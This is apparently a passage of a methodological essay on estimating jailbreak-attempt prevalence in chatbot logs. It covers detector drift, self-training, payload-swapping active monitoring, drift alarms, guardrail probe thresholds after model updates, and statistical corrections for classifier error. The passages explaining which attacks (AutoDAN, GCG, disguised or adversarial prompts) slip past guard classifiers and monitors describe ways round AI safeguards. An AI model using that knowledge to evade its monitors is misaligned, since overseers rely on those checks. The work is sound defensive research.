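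Ordinary traffic can change a lot. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports that text generation grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of the tasks in WildChat between early 2023 and September 2024, while looking up simple facts fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. If some of the new writing tasks were fiction, a classifier that tends to flag stories would have raised more false alarms. Later in the log, the number of conversations spiked sharply several times, mostly because of near-identical prompts for tasks such as translation. The researchers left out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of these spikes. If such prompts doubled the number of messages in a month and none was a jailbreak attempt, the prevalence of attempts would halve with no change in their number.

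A service may also change its rules to forbid something new, which can change the correct label for a message, though Piet and colleagues assume that this label never changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how the developers of a commercial guard model updated it over six rounds to cover new forms of jailbreak and new categories of harm. If the bakery extended its rule from the ginger cake recipe to the icing, an old trick aimed at the icing would start to count as a jailbreak attempt. A researcher can avoid a jump in the count from such a change by applying one set of rules to the whole log.

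### How JailbreaksOverTime simulates ten months of attempts

Few public collections of jailbreak prompts record when people used each prompt. Piet and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, JailbreaksOverTime, with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts are based on exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on exploits. Another 900 come from JailbreakHub prompts that the researchers relabelled. The benign prompts come from WildChat.

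JailbreakChat recorded votes but not how often people used each exploit, so the researchers simulated daily use. They estimated each exploit's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) for every day from 188 archived copies of the site. They treated the day an exploit received the most net votes as its first appearance.

They then drew ten exploits for each day. On average, half the draws imitated novices, who choose exploits in proportion to each exploit's net votes, and half imitated experienced users, who choose in proportion to how fast the votes are rising. If exploit A has 300 net votes and gains two a day, while exploit B has 100 and gains six, a novice would choose A 75% of the time and an experienced user would choose it 25% of the time, so each exploit would make up about half of the day's draws.

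The researchers filled the payload gap in each exploit with a different harmful request from existing collections, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising payloads. They did the same for the JailbreakHub exploits that lacked a request.

### A fixed detector and one that retrains itself

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month of labelled data and tested it on the next nine months. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreak prompts the model missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If the 3,900 prompts were spread evenly over the ten months, 5.5% of one month's prompts would be only about 21, so one newly popular exploit could account for the whole rise.

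The researchers also tested self-training. Each week, the current detector labeled all the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next week's detector on these labels and all the earlier data, treating the labels as correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this method had a recall of 99.7% over the whole test period, compared with 95.8% for the fixed detector. Weekly retraining on the true labels also gave 99.7%, so human labels for the later months would not have improved recall.

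Self-training works only if the detector already labels most new attempts correctly. When users make small changes to a known exploit, the detector still recognises most of the new versions, and training on them helps it recognise the next ones. If an entirely different kind of exploit appears, the detector will label it benign, and retraining will reinforce the mistake. In this benchmark, the fixed detector's confidence in its labels for jailbreak prompts fell only gradually, which gave the self-trained detector time to adapt.

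The first training set must also be large enough for the detector's early labels to be reliable. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1% under different conditions. TinyLlama is a smaller language model. In the last row, the researchers trained only a final classification layer on top of an unchanged Llama model.

| First training set, retraining interval and model | No retraining | Own labels | True labels |
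|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly, Llama | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week, weekly, Llama | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week, monthly, Llama | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week, every two months, Llama | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly, TinyLlama | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| One month, weekly, final layer only | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In four of the six rows, the detector did worse after training on its own labels than with no retraining. Some of these differences may be chance, because the researchers ran most of the experiments only once. When they repeated the main comparison ten times, the fixed detector's recall had a margin of error of two percentage points. The effect of self-training also depends on the threshold. With one week of initial data and a false-positive rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training raised recall from 95.5% to 97.3%.

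Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about would save computing time, but it reduced recall from 99.8% to 97.8% when the researchers used half of each week's prompts, and to 96.8% when they used a tenth. The detector's labels are most likely to be wrong for these prompts, so a training set made up of them contains more mistakes.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tests a related method, which updates guard models with prompts that look unlike their training data. It measures recall on successive waves of new attacks and checks whether the updated models still classify familiar prompts correctly. Both checks are needed for a log that covers several years, because a detector that gets better at catching new exploits but worse at catching old ones would undercount attempts in the early years.

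### Testing an exploit with other requests

Self-training cannot be relied on to find a radically new exploit, so Piet and colleagues added a second method, active monitoring, which needs no labelled examples. It tests whether an exploit works, whatever its wording:

1. Mistral answers the prompt. The test continues only if OpenAI's moderation API flags the reply as harmful.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the exploit from the payload and puts a gap in the payload's place. It did this correctly in 95% of trial cases.
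3. A program fills the gap with ten other harmful requests in turn, each for a different kind of harm, and sends each version to Mistral.
4. The moderation API identifies the kinds of harm in the ten replies. The method flags the original prompt if it finds at least five.

A reusable exploit should produce many kinds of harm, so counting kinds of harm instead of harmful replies separates them from other prompts. If the original prompt contained no real exploit, Mistral should refuse most of the new requests. If the prompt was a long story written for one purpose, Mistral may ignore the new requests and continue the story ten times, producing ten harmful replies but only one kind of harm.

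At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreak prompts that drew a harmful reply from Mistral, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak prompts. It misses attempts that Mistral refuses and those with a harmless payload. It also missed some very long exploits that left Mistral little or no room to reply. Active monitoring is therefore a poor tool for counting attempts, because the count should include failed ones.

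Active monitoring did much better than the self-trained detector on two kinds of automated attack absent from the benchmark. It caught 40% of 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 59% of 1,200 GCG prompts, while the self-trained detector caught 9% and 12%. Most of active monitoring's misses occurred because GPT-4o-mini could not separate the exploit from the payload when part of the prompt was gibberish.

The second method adds little on the benchmark. Flagging every prompt that either method flagged raised recall from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. The second method's main use is to alert people to new exploits, which they can then label for the detector's next training set.

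### How far the benchmark's results apply to real logs

Drift in JailbreaksOverTime is slow partly because half of the simulated users choose exploits by accumulated votes, which change slowly. Real users may abandon an exploit as soon as a chatbot update blocks it, but an exploit with 300 votes would remain popular in the benchmark. Since self-training depends on slow drift, its success on the benchmark is weak evidence that it would work as well on real traffic. The 900 JailbreakHub prompts have real dates, but these show when people posted the prompts, not how many people used them.

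The jailbreak prompts and the benign prompts come from different sources, so a detector may also learn to tell the sources apart. Tests on datasets left out of training have shown that some other detectors do this. Drift would then look milder than it is, because new exploits from the same websites would share the features the detector had learned. A detector that isn't retrained might lose accuracy faster on a real log.

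Piet and colleagues excluded attempts spread over several messages and attempts written for a single purpose. These may change differently over time, and the researchers suggest collecting them in a future dataset. They also assume that users neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. The data end in December 2023, so the measured loss of 5.3 percentage points over nine months is not an estimate for more recent logs.

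### Alarms for shifting traffic

Human labels arrive slowly, so some researchers look for drift in the classifier's scores instead. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set of earlier scores. The alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the gap at that point is 0.30. The alarm sounds if the largest gap exceeds a limit set using streams of harmless prompts.

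Leong ran 800 tests of an alarm meant to detect changes in the kind of prompt, using four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 prompts of another kind, most of them harmful. In 86.8% of the tests, the alarm sounded only after the switch and stayed silent on a separate harmless stream. The other tests failed because of false alarms rather than missed switches. With the shorter of the two windows tested, the alarm sounded an average of about 40 prompts after the switch.

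A switch from harmless to mostly harmful prompts is much larger than most changes in a chat log. When the new prompts were mixed with ordinary ones, the alarm detected them at least 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of the traffic. In a log where 2% of messages are jailbreak attempts, only 2% of the messages would look different even if every user making those attempts changed tactics. CUSUM, an alternative that adds up small deviations over time, detected new prompts making up 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts in a simulation. However, its false-alarm rate on varied harmless traffic was near 100% in one run and about 7% in another.

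The original alarm's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic mixed ordinary questions with code, creative writing and longer conversations. Resetting the limit on similar traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%.

A correct alarm shows only that the scores have changed, which can happen without any loss of accuracy if attempts become more common. But the drift that most harms recall may not change the scores at all, because a well-disguised attempt scores about as low as a harmless message. Leong streamed 22 prompts built to fool one classifier, and the alarm on that classifier's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs. The alarm on Llama Guard's scores sounded in 14 of 40 runs, since Llama Guard still gave most of the prompts high scores. Running a second classifier on the log can therefore reveal changes that the first one misses.

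Another option is to compare a model's internal activations instead of the scores. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* does this for whole batches of prompts, using attack-free traffic as the reference. Such a test could detect new forms of prompt even if the classifier scores them as harmless, but the many ordinary messages in a batch still make them harder to detect.

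Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, address a narrower problem: whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a type of attack that the detector's developers have not seen. For each known type k, they measure how far a new prompt's activations are from the centre of that type, then compare this distance with those of n stored examples:

p = (1 + number of stored examples at least as far away) ÷ (n + 1)

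If three of 99 stored examples are at least as far away as the prompt, p is 0.04, so the prompt is unusual for that type. The method averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known type and keeps the lowest average, which belongs to the best-fitting type. It raises an alarm if this lowest average stays above a limit for three prompts in a row. A switch from one known type to another should not trigger the alarm, because some known type still fits.

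This version of the alarm detected 45.8% of switches to an unseen type within 500 prompts. A second version, which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams of a single known type. Unseen attack types that resembled a known one were much harder to detect, though a detector may already be more likely to recognise them.

Qian and colleagues' method assumes that every prompt in the stream is an attack. To apply it to a chat log, a researcher would first have to use a classifier to select likely attempts. Any new type of attempt that the classifier missed could not set off the method's alarm.

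### Thresholds that fail after a model update

Some detectors use a language model's activations as input, so their error rates can change when a developer updates that model, even if users behave as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the model with a later version and left the probe and threshold unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

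| Update | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions | 1.0% → 15.1% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% → about 0.1% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

AUROC hardly changed because it depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an update adds 0.2 to every score. The ranking stays the same, but the probe now flags every benign prompt that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7.

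On a log where 2% of messages are harmful, the first update would raise the flag rate from 1.8% to 16.4%, and the second would lower it from about 2.5% to 0.8%. Changes this large may be uncommon in practice. Nine of the 11 failures involved replacing a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Only two of the eight updates between instruction-following models caused a failure.

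The fix needs no new labels. Shire and Kim scored stored benign prompts with the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In the nine tests where they report this, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Recall did not always recover fully; after the first update in the table, it was 35.1% at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update.

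A researcher who runs an old log through an open model can avoid the problem by keeping the same version. A company that monitors its chatbot's own activations, as Anthropic does with Claude, has to recheck the threshold whenever the chatbot changes. Flag rates from before and after an update are comparable only if the company knows the error rates for both.

### False trends in a log that covers several years

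Creo and colleagues report that the toxicity of users' messages in WildChat stayed about the same from month to month, while the toxicity of the chatbots' replies fell in June 2023 and stayed lower. They attribute the fall to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and conclude that chatbots became safer while users' attempts remained stable.

Stable toxicity is weak evidence that the number of jailbreak attempts stayed stable. If users had replaced blunt requests with polite role-plays, the study would have counted many of the new attempts as normal conversations. Attempts could then have become more common while toxicity stayed the same or fell.

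Counting harmful replies instead would have created the opposite false trend. Attempts would have seemed to decline after the June 2023 updates because the same attempts would have produced fewer harmful replies. Active monitoring would avoid this if a fixed model such as Mistral answered every prompt, but not if the researcher used the chatbot's original replies for the first step.

Retraining a detector as the log grows can also create a trend, because its recall may improve from year to year. Rescoring the whole log with one version removes this effect, but that version may still detect attempts better in some years than in others. A detector trained on early attempts will tend to miss later tactics, which makes attempts seem to decline, while one trained only on recent attempts will tend to miss old tactics, which makes attempts seem to rise. If both detectors show a rise across the same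 log, differences in recall are unlikely to be the cause, though changes in ordinary traffic still could be.

A more direct check is to have people label random samples of flagged and unflagged messages from every period. The annotators should see the messages without dates and with all periods mixed together. Otherwise their standards may shift as they work through the log, which would introduce a false trend into the labels as well.

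## Correcting prevalence estimates for classifier error

Researchers who know how often a classifier errs on a log can work back from its flag rate to the prevalence of jailbreak attempts. The flag rate p depends on the prevalence π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F:

p = πR + (1 − π)F = F + π(R − F)

Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by R − F gives

π = (p − F) ÷ (R − F)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The subtraction removes the flags that would occur even in a log without attempts, and the division scales up the rest to account for missed attempts.

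If the error rates are known exactly, the choice of threshold does not affect the corrected estimate. Suppose that 10% of the messages in a log are jailbreak attempts. At a low threshold, a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%, so it flags 27.5% of the log. At a high threshold, it has a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 5.9%. The estimator gives (27.5 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20) = 10% in the first case and (5.9 − 1) ÷ (50 − 1) = 10% in the second.

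Statisticians call R − F Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags attempts and other messages equally often. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the estimator fails when J is 0, because the flag rate is then the same at any prevalence. A toxicity scorer on the bakery's log would have this problem if customers who want the ginger cake recipe were no ruder than other customers.

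A flag rate can also be right by accident. False alarms and misses cancel when (1 − π)F = π(1 − R), which happens at a prevalence of

π* = F ÷ (1 − R + F)

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) derive π*, the prevalence at which the flag rate equals the true prevalence, in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They derive it for a system that measures how often Pinterest users see content that breaks the site's rules. The flag rate is too high below π* and too low above it. For example, a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate gives the right total at a prevalence of 4.8%, although it misses a fifth of the attempts and a fifth of its flags are wrong.

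### OpenAI's endpoint on ToxicChat

OpenAI's moderation endpoint came fairly close to such an accident on ToxicChat, where Lin and colleagues labelled 7.10% of prompts as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreaking. The endpoint had a recall of 11.7% and a precision of 84.3% on toxic prompts, so its flag rate was about

p = 0.0710 × 0.117 ÷ 0.843 ≈ 0.985%

Using the endpoint's flag rate as the jailbreak rate would underestimate the true rate by less than half, even though the endpoint flagged only 10.5% of the jailbreak prompts. Those correct flags made up 0.18% of all prompts. The other 0.80% were flags on prompts without the jailbreaking label, most of them toxic for some other reason. As a jailbreak detector, the endpoint therefore had a false-positive rate of 0.80 ÷ 98.25, or 0.816%, and more than four in five of its flags were wrong.

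These figures are approximate. The two prevalence rates describe the whole dataset, while recall and precision come from the test half. Lin and colleagues measured precision only on prompts that people had read, so the calculation leaves out any flags on unread prompts. The recall of 10.5% means that just nine of 86 jailbreak prompts were caught.

Here R − F is 0.097, and dividing by it multiplies any error in p − F about tenfold. The table shows the estimates for a flag rate of 0.985% and a recall of 10.5% when the assumed false-positive rate is slightly wrong.

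| False-positive rate used | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 0.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.816% | 1.75% |
| 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 1.0% | −0.2% |

The third row is correct only because the 0.816% was calculated from the known prevalence. A researcher with a new log would have to measure the false-positive rate separately. Measuring it on 5,000 prompts, about the size of ToxicChat's test half, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.1%. Across that interval, the estimated prevalence falls from nearly 4% to below zero.

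The endpoint's flag rate hardly depends on how many jailbreak prompts there are. It would be 0.82% with none, 0.99% at ToxicChat's rate and 1.16% at twice that rate. Small changes in the number of other toxic prompts could easily hide these differences.

### Why false positives matter most when attempts are rare

Dobi and colleagues express the error in a flag rate as a share of the true prevalence:

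(p − π) ÷ π = F ÷ π − (1 − R + F)

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate has a flag rate of 0.19%, which overestimates prevalence by 90%. Lowering recall to 50% reduces the overestimate to 50%. Misses can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but the relative error from false positives is roughly the false-positive rate divided by prevalence, which grows without limit as attempts become rarer.

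False positives also dominate the uncertainty of a corrected estimate. If researchers measure p, R and F on separate samples, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(π) ≈ [Var(p) + π² Var(R) + (1 − π)² Var(F)] ÷ (R − F)²

When π is 0.1%, the formula multiplies the variance of R by one millionth and that of F by almost 1, so researchers should use most of their validation labels on innocent messages. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 labeled innocent messages.

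Pinterest's labeler is a language model, and its developers tune the prompt to keep false positives low while maintaining recall. They normally publish the uncorrected rate on internal dashboards and correct it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. On ToxicChat, the endpoint's false-positive rate for jailbreak prompts was 83% of its flag rate, well above that threshold. Its flag rate would therefore need correction, but its recall is too low for a stable one.

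Label errors tend to inflate estimates of low rates, so Pinterest checks a sudden rise before accepting it as real. Staff rerun the labeler on the same items, and experts review the positives that most influence the estimate.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the estimator often gives a negative prevalence and that researchers often treat a test's error rates as exact, although they come from limited data. Both problems arose in COVID-19 surveys. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that even Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which allows for uncertain error rates, performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation.

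A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many resampled versions of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier that identifies similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged three of 94 others. Each of 10,000 rounds resamples the 82 papers, draws a new recall and false-positive rate, and applies the correction. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling papers instead of pairs accounts for the way pairs from the same paper resemble each other. For a chat log, researchers could resample users, since one person may paste the same prompt many times.

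The same study sets an estimate to zero if the flag rate is below the false-positive rate of 3.2%. This avoids a negative estimate, but a zero produced this way is not evidence that positives are absent. The false-positive rate is based on three errors among 94 pairs, so it could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

### When a classifier flags nothing

No correction can estimate the prevalence of jailbreak attempts from the output of a classifier that cannot detect them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore, where an automated gate decided whether each test conversation had failed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 separate defects, such as mishandled order confirmations.

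When the classifier flags nothing, p = 0 and the numerator of the estimator is −F, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate. Dividing by a low recall does not raise the estimate above zero, because there are no flags to scale up.

However, the language model that scored the conversations did note suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220. Its form had no category for most of these defects, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about confirmations or the shopping cart under "brand voice". The gate used only crashes and a few fixed checks, not the scores. A moderation tool without a jailbreak category could miss attempts in the same way, even if its underlying model can recognise them.

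A zero flag rate is informative if researchers know that recall is high. If a classifier with 80% recall flags none of 10,000 randomly chosen messages, the 95% upper limit on the flag rate is about 0.03%, and the upper limit on prevalence is about 0.04%. The gate's recall on the 23 defects was zero, with an upper limit of 14%, so researchers could not do this calculation. They would have to read some of the conversations the gate passed.

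### Error rates borrowed from another log

The correction also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in the log as in the validation set. This assumption holds if only the prevalence differs, but not if the log contains different kinds of jailbreak attempts or innocent messages.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that two attack methods can swap places in a ranking if a judge makes different errors on the replies to each. The same can happen when two chat platforms are ranked by jailbreak prevalence, and a careless correction can make the problem worse. In the invented example below, a researcher measures error rates on platform B and uses them for both platforms.

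| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 3% | 2% |
| Recall | 50% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 2% |
| Flag rate | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Estimate with B's error rates | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Attempts are 50% more common on A, but the flag rates suggest that they are about 50% more common on B. After the correction, B appears to have almost four times as many attempts as A.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which a judge's accuracy depended on whose text it was judging. When Mistral Large marked two chatbots' answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's, and the confidence interval for the second value included zero. Fiedler shows that using one set of error rates for both chatbots causes a bias that grows in proportion to 1 ÷ J. In one comparison, the shared correction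 put the wrong chatbot ahead with high confidence.

Validation sets are often too small to show whether a classifier's error rates differ between target models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, an automated evaluator wrongly marked 0 of 100 failed jailbreak attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 as successful, 2 of 100 against GPT-5.5 and 4 of 87 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The confidence intervals overlap, but the true rates could still differ severalfold. Recall is even less certain. The evaluator missed 21 of 85 successful jailbreaks against Gemini, but the samples for the other two models contained no successful jailbreaks, so recall on those models can't be estimated.

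More than 99% of ToxicChat is English, and recall measured on English prompts may be useless for a log in many languages. Perspective API, for example, can score the same insult very differently in two languages. The date of the prompts also matters because users change their tactics, and ToxicChat's prompts cover two weeks in 2023.

The causes of false positives differ between platforms. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 was biased against the word "you" in news comments but not in chatbot conversations. Haiku flagged non-toxic news comments containing the word 17 percentage points more often than other non-toxic news comments. On the forum Gab, the difference was 28 points. A researcher therefore could not use Haiku's error rates on news comments to correct a prevalence estimate based on its flags in a chat log.

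Error rates can also vary within a single log. Haiku's error rates on the news comments differed between levels of replies, so dividing by R − F did not give the true trend in toxicity. Instead, it increased Haiku's false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 percentage points per level. Yue and Vance tried the textbook correction on 441 combinations of labeler, dataset and statistic, and in 56% of them it moved the result further from the human one.

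Collecting human labels from every group avoids this problem but makes each group's estimate less precise. Splitting a fixed number of labels equally among ten months of a log would make each month's interval about three times as wide as the interval for the whole period.

### Samples that a classifier selected

Human labels from the right log can still give a misleading prevalence estimate if a classifier chose which messages people read. For example, OpenAI's moderation API and Llama Guard selected the user prompts in *WildTeaming at Scale*, 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat.

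The researchers knew that the API misses subtle prompts, so they also accepted conversations in which it had flagged only the reply. This recovers some attempts but not politely worded ones that failed, since neither the prompt nor the reply is likely to be flagged. The procedure works for finding tactics, but dividing the number of prompts it finds by the size of the logs does not give the prevalence of jailbreak attempts.

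Such a collection would also exaggerate recall. Suppose that a log contains 1,000 attempts and an API flags 105 of them. A new detector catches 90% of those 105 but only 20% of the other 895. Its recall is 90% on the flagged attempts but 27% on all 1,000. A researcher who divided its number of correct flags by 0.9 would estimate less than a third of the true number of attempts.

ToxicChat's labels have a milder form of the problem. Lin and colleagues did not read 4,668 prompts that had low Perspective scores. In their trial, this shortcut would have missed one of 48 toxic prompts, but with such a small sample, the true share missed could be as high as 11%. The trial did not measure how many jailbreak prompts the shortcut would miss.

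If 1% of the unread prompts were jailbreak attempts, the dataset would contain about 47 more attempts, and its jailbreak rate would be 2.2% instead of 1.75%. The endpoint's recall would also fall if it had not flagged them. Reading a random 300 of the unread prompts would give a good idea of how many are attempts. If none were, the share among all the unread prompts would probably be below 1%.

### Random and stratified samples

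The simplest sound design uses no classifier, so the estimate does not depend on a classifier's unknown error rates. Researchers draw messages at random, have people label them and report the share that are jailbreak attempts. If they find 40 in 2,000, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 2.7%. The drawback is the labeling required. Estimating a prevalence of 2% to within a tenth of its value takes about 19,000 labels, and a prevalence of 0.1% takes about 384,000.

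A classifier can reduce the number of labels if researchers use its scores only to decide where to look:

1. Score every message and divide the log into bands by score.
2. Draw a random sample from each band, including the lowest, and sample more heavily where scores are high.
3. Have people label the samples without seeing the scores.
4. Multiply the share of attempts in each band by that band's share of the log, and add up the results.

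If band h contains a share W of the log, and annotators find that a share q of the n messages sampled from it are attempts, then

π = Σ W_h q_h

standard error = √[Σ W_h² q_h(1 − q_h) ÷ n_h]

The fourth step is essential. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used this design on 46,479 machine translations from Pali, with a panel of language models in place of human annotators. It deliberately oversampled translations likely to be wrong, and 6.9% of the sample had major errors. After weighting, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

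The next table applies the design to an invented log of a million messages, with 4,000 human labels.

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Attempts found | Estimated attempts in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 20,000 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 10,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 80,000 | 800 | 40 (5%) | 4,000 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 2,700 | 11 (0.41%) | 3,667 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 301 | 17,667 |

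The estimated prevalence is 1.77%, although 7.5% of the labelled messages are attempts. The standard error is 0.134 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.50% to 2.03%. A simple random sample would need about 9,700 labels for the same precision. Labelling 4,000 messages takes one person 67 hours at a minute per message.

The lowest band contributes two thirds of the variance because each of the 11 attempts found there represents 333 in the log. Annotators find few in this band, but skipping it would miss a fifth of all attempts.

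Human errors matter most in this band too. If annotators wrongly marked 0.2% of its innocent messages as attempts, about five of the 11 attempts found there would be false, and the estimate would be 0.18 points too high. It is therefore worth having two more people check all 11 and some of the messages marked innocent. On Pinterest's test sets, a majority vote of three reviewers had a false-positive rate 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's.

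The most efficient sample size for each band is proportional to W_h√[q_h(1 − q_h)], which gives roughly 475, 830 and 2,700 in the example. Researchers do not know q in advance, but they can estimate it by labeling a small pilot sample. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tested sampling designs on online comments and recommends pilot samples and bands with equal numbers of messages. The best designs needed up to half fewer labels than random sampling, and the worst did no better than it.

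Sampling high-scoring items too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling items in proportion to their score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

A poor classifier does not bias this design's estimates, because its scores are never treated as labels. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the scores in their simulation, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. The design loses this protection if any band of messages has no chance of being selected, as happened with ToxicChat's unread prompts.

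### Combining human labels with a classifier's

Prediction-powered inference uses the classifier's flags on the whole log as a first estimate, then corrects them with human labels from a random sample. The correction is the average difference between the two in the sample:

π = flag rate in the whole log − (flag rate in the sample − share of attempts in the sample)

Suppose a classifier flags 2.6% of the messages in a log of one million. In a random sample of 5,000 of them, it flags 2.7%, while people label 2.1% as jailbreak attempts. The classifier overestimates prevalence in the sample by 0.6 percentage points, and subtracting this from 2.6% gives an estimate of 2.0% for the whole log. This method does not require separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate, and it never divides by a small number.

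A refinement called PPI++ lets researchers choose how far to trust the classifier:

π = share of attempts in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the whole log − flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the classifier has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the basic method. Researchers choose the λ that minimizes the variance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) gives the variance of each method and proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. The next table applies its formulas to a log of a million messages with 2% prevalence, using a random sample of 5,000 human-labeled messages and a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

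| Method | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.39 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.40 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.33 points |
| PPI++, with λ = 0.62 | 0.28 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is slightly less precise than an estimate made directly from the human labels that supplied its error rates. With the OpenAI endpoint's error rates on ToxicChat, however, its interval would be nearly eight times as wide. A researcher who has a labeled random sample from the log therefore has little reason to use the estimator. It is more useful when the error rates come from a separate validation set, but then they may not apply to the log.

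PPI++ also helps little when the classifier is weak. With the endpoint's error rates, it would reduce the variance of the prevalence estimate by less than 2%. The reduction depends on how well the flags agree with the human labels, and the endpoint misses nine in ten jailbreak prompts.

Random sampling can also leave too few informative labels. In simulated tests by Yue and Vance, 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value in as few as 55% of cases for some statistics. They propose Threadsafe, which uses a labeler's scores both to choose which messages humans label and to predict the remaining labels. It weights each human correction by the inverse of the message's chance of selection, much as in stratified sampling. Its intervals had about the right coverage with 250 or more labels, and 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise in toxicity.

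### Latent-class models

Researchers who have several classifiers but no human labels can use a latent-class model, which treats the true label as hidden and estimates the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of flags. With three classifiers, each message has one of eight possible patterns. The shares of messages with each pattern add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. That is just enough to solve for seven unknowns: the prevalence and each classifier's recall and false-positive rate.

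This works only if the classifiers' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose that 1% of messages are blunt jailbreak attempts, which each of three classifiers flags 90% of the time. Another 1% are polite role-play attempts, which each classifier flags only 1% of the time, as often as it flags innocent messages. The model will estimate a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 90%, but the true figures are 2% and about 45%. It will still fit the data perfectly, because the polite attempts produce the same pattern of flags as innocent messages.

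Language models are especially likely to break the independence assumption. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine model judges on 1,000 items and found that together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) addresses repeated ratings by a single model, adding a term for the tendency of some items to receive the same wrong rating repeatedly. The models' own ratings of item difficulty explained at most 35% of this tendency, partly because the models rated almost every item as easy. A model that repeatedly misses a disguised jailbreak attempt may be equally confident each time.

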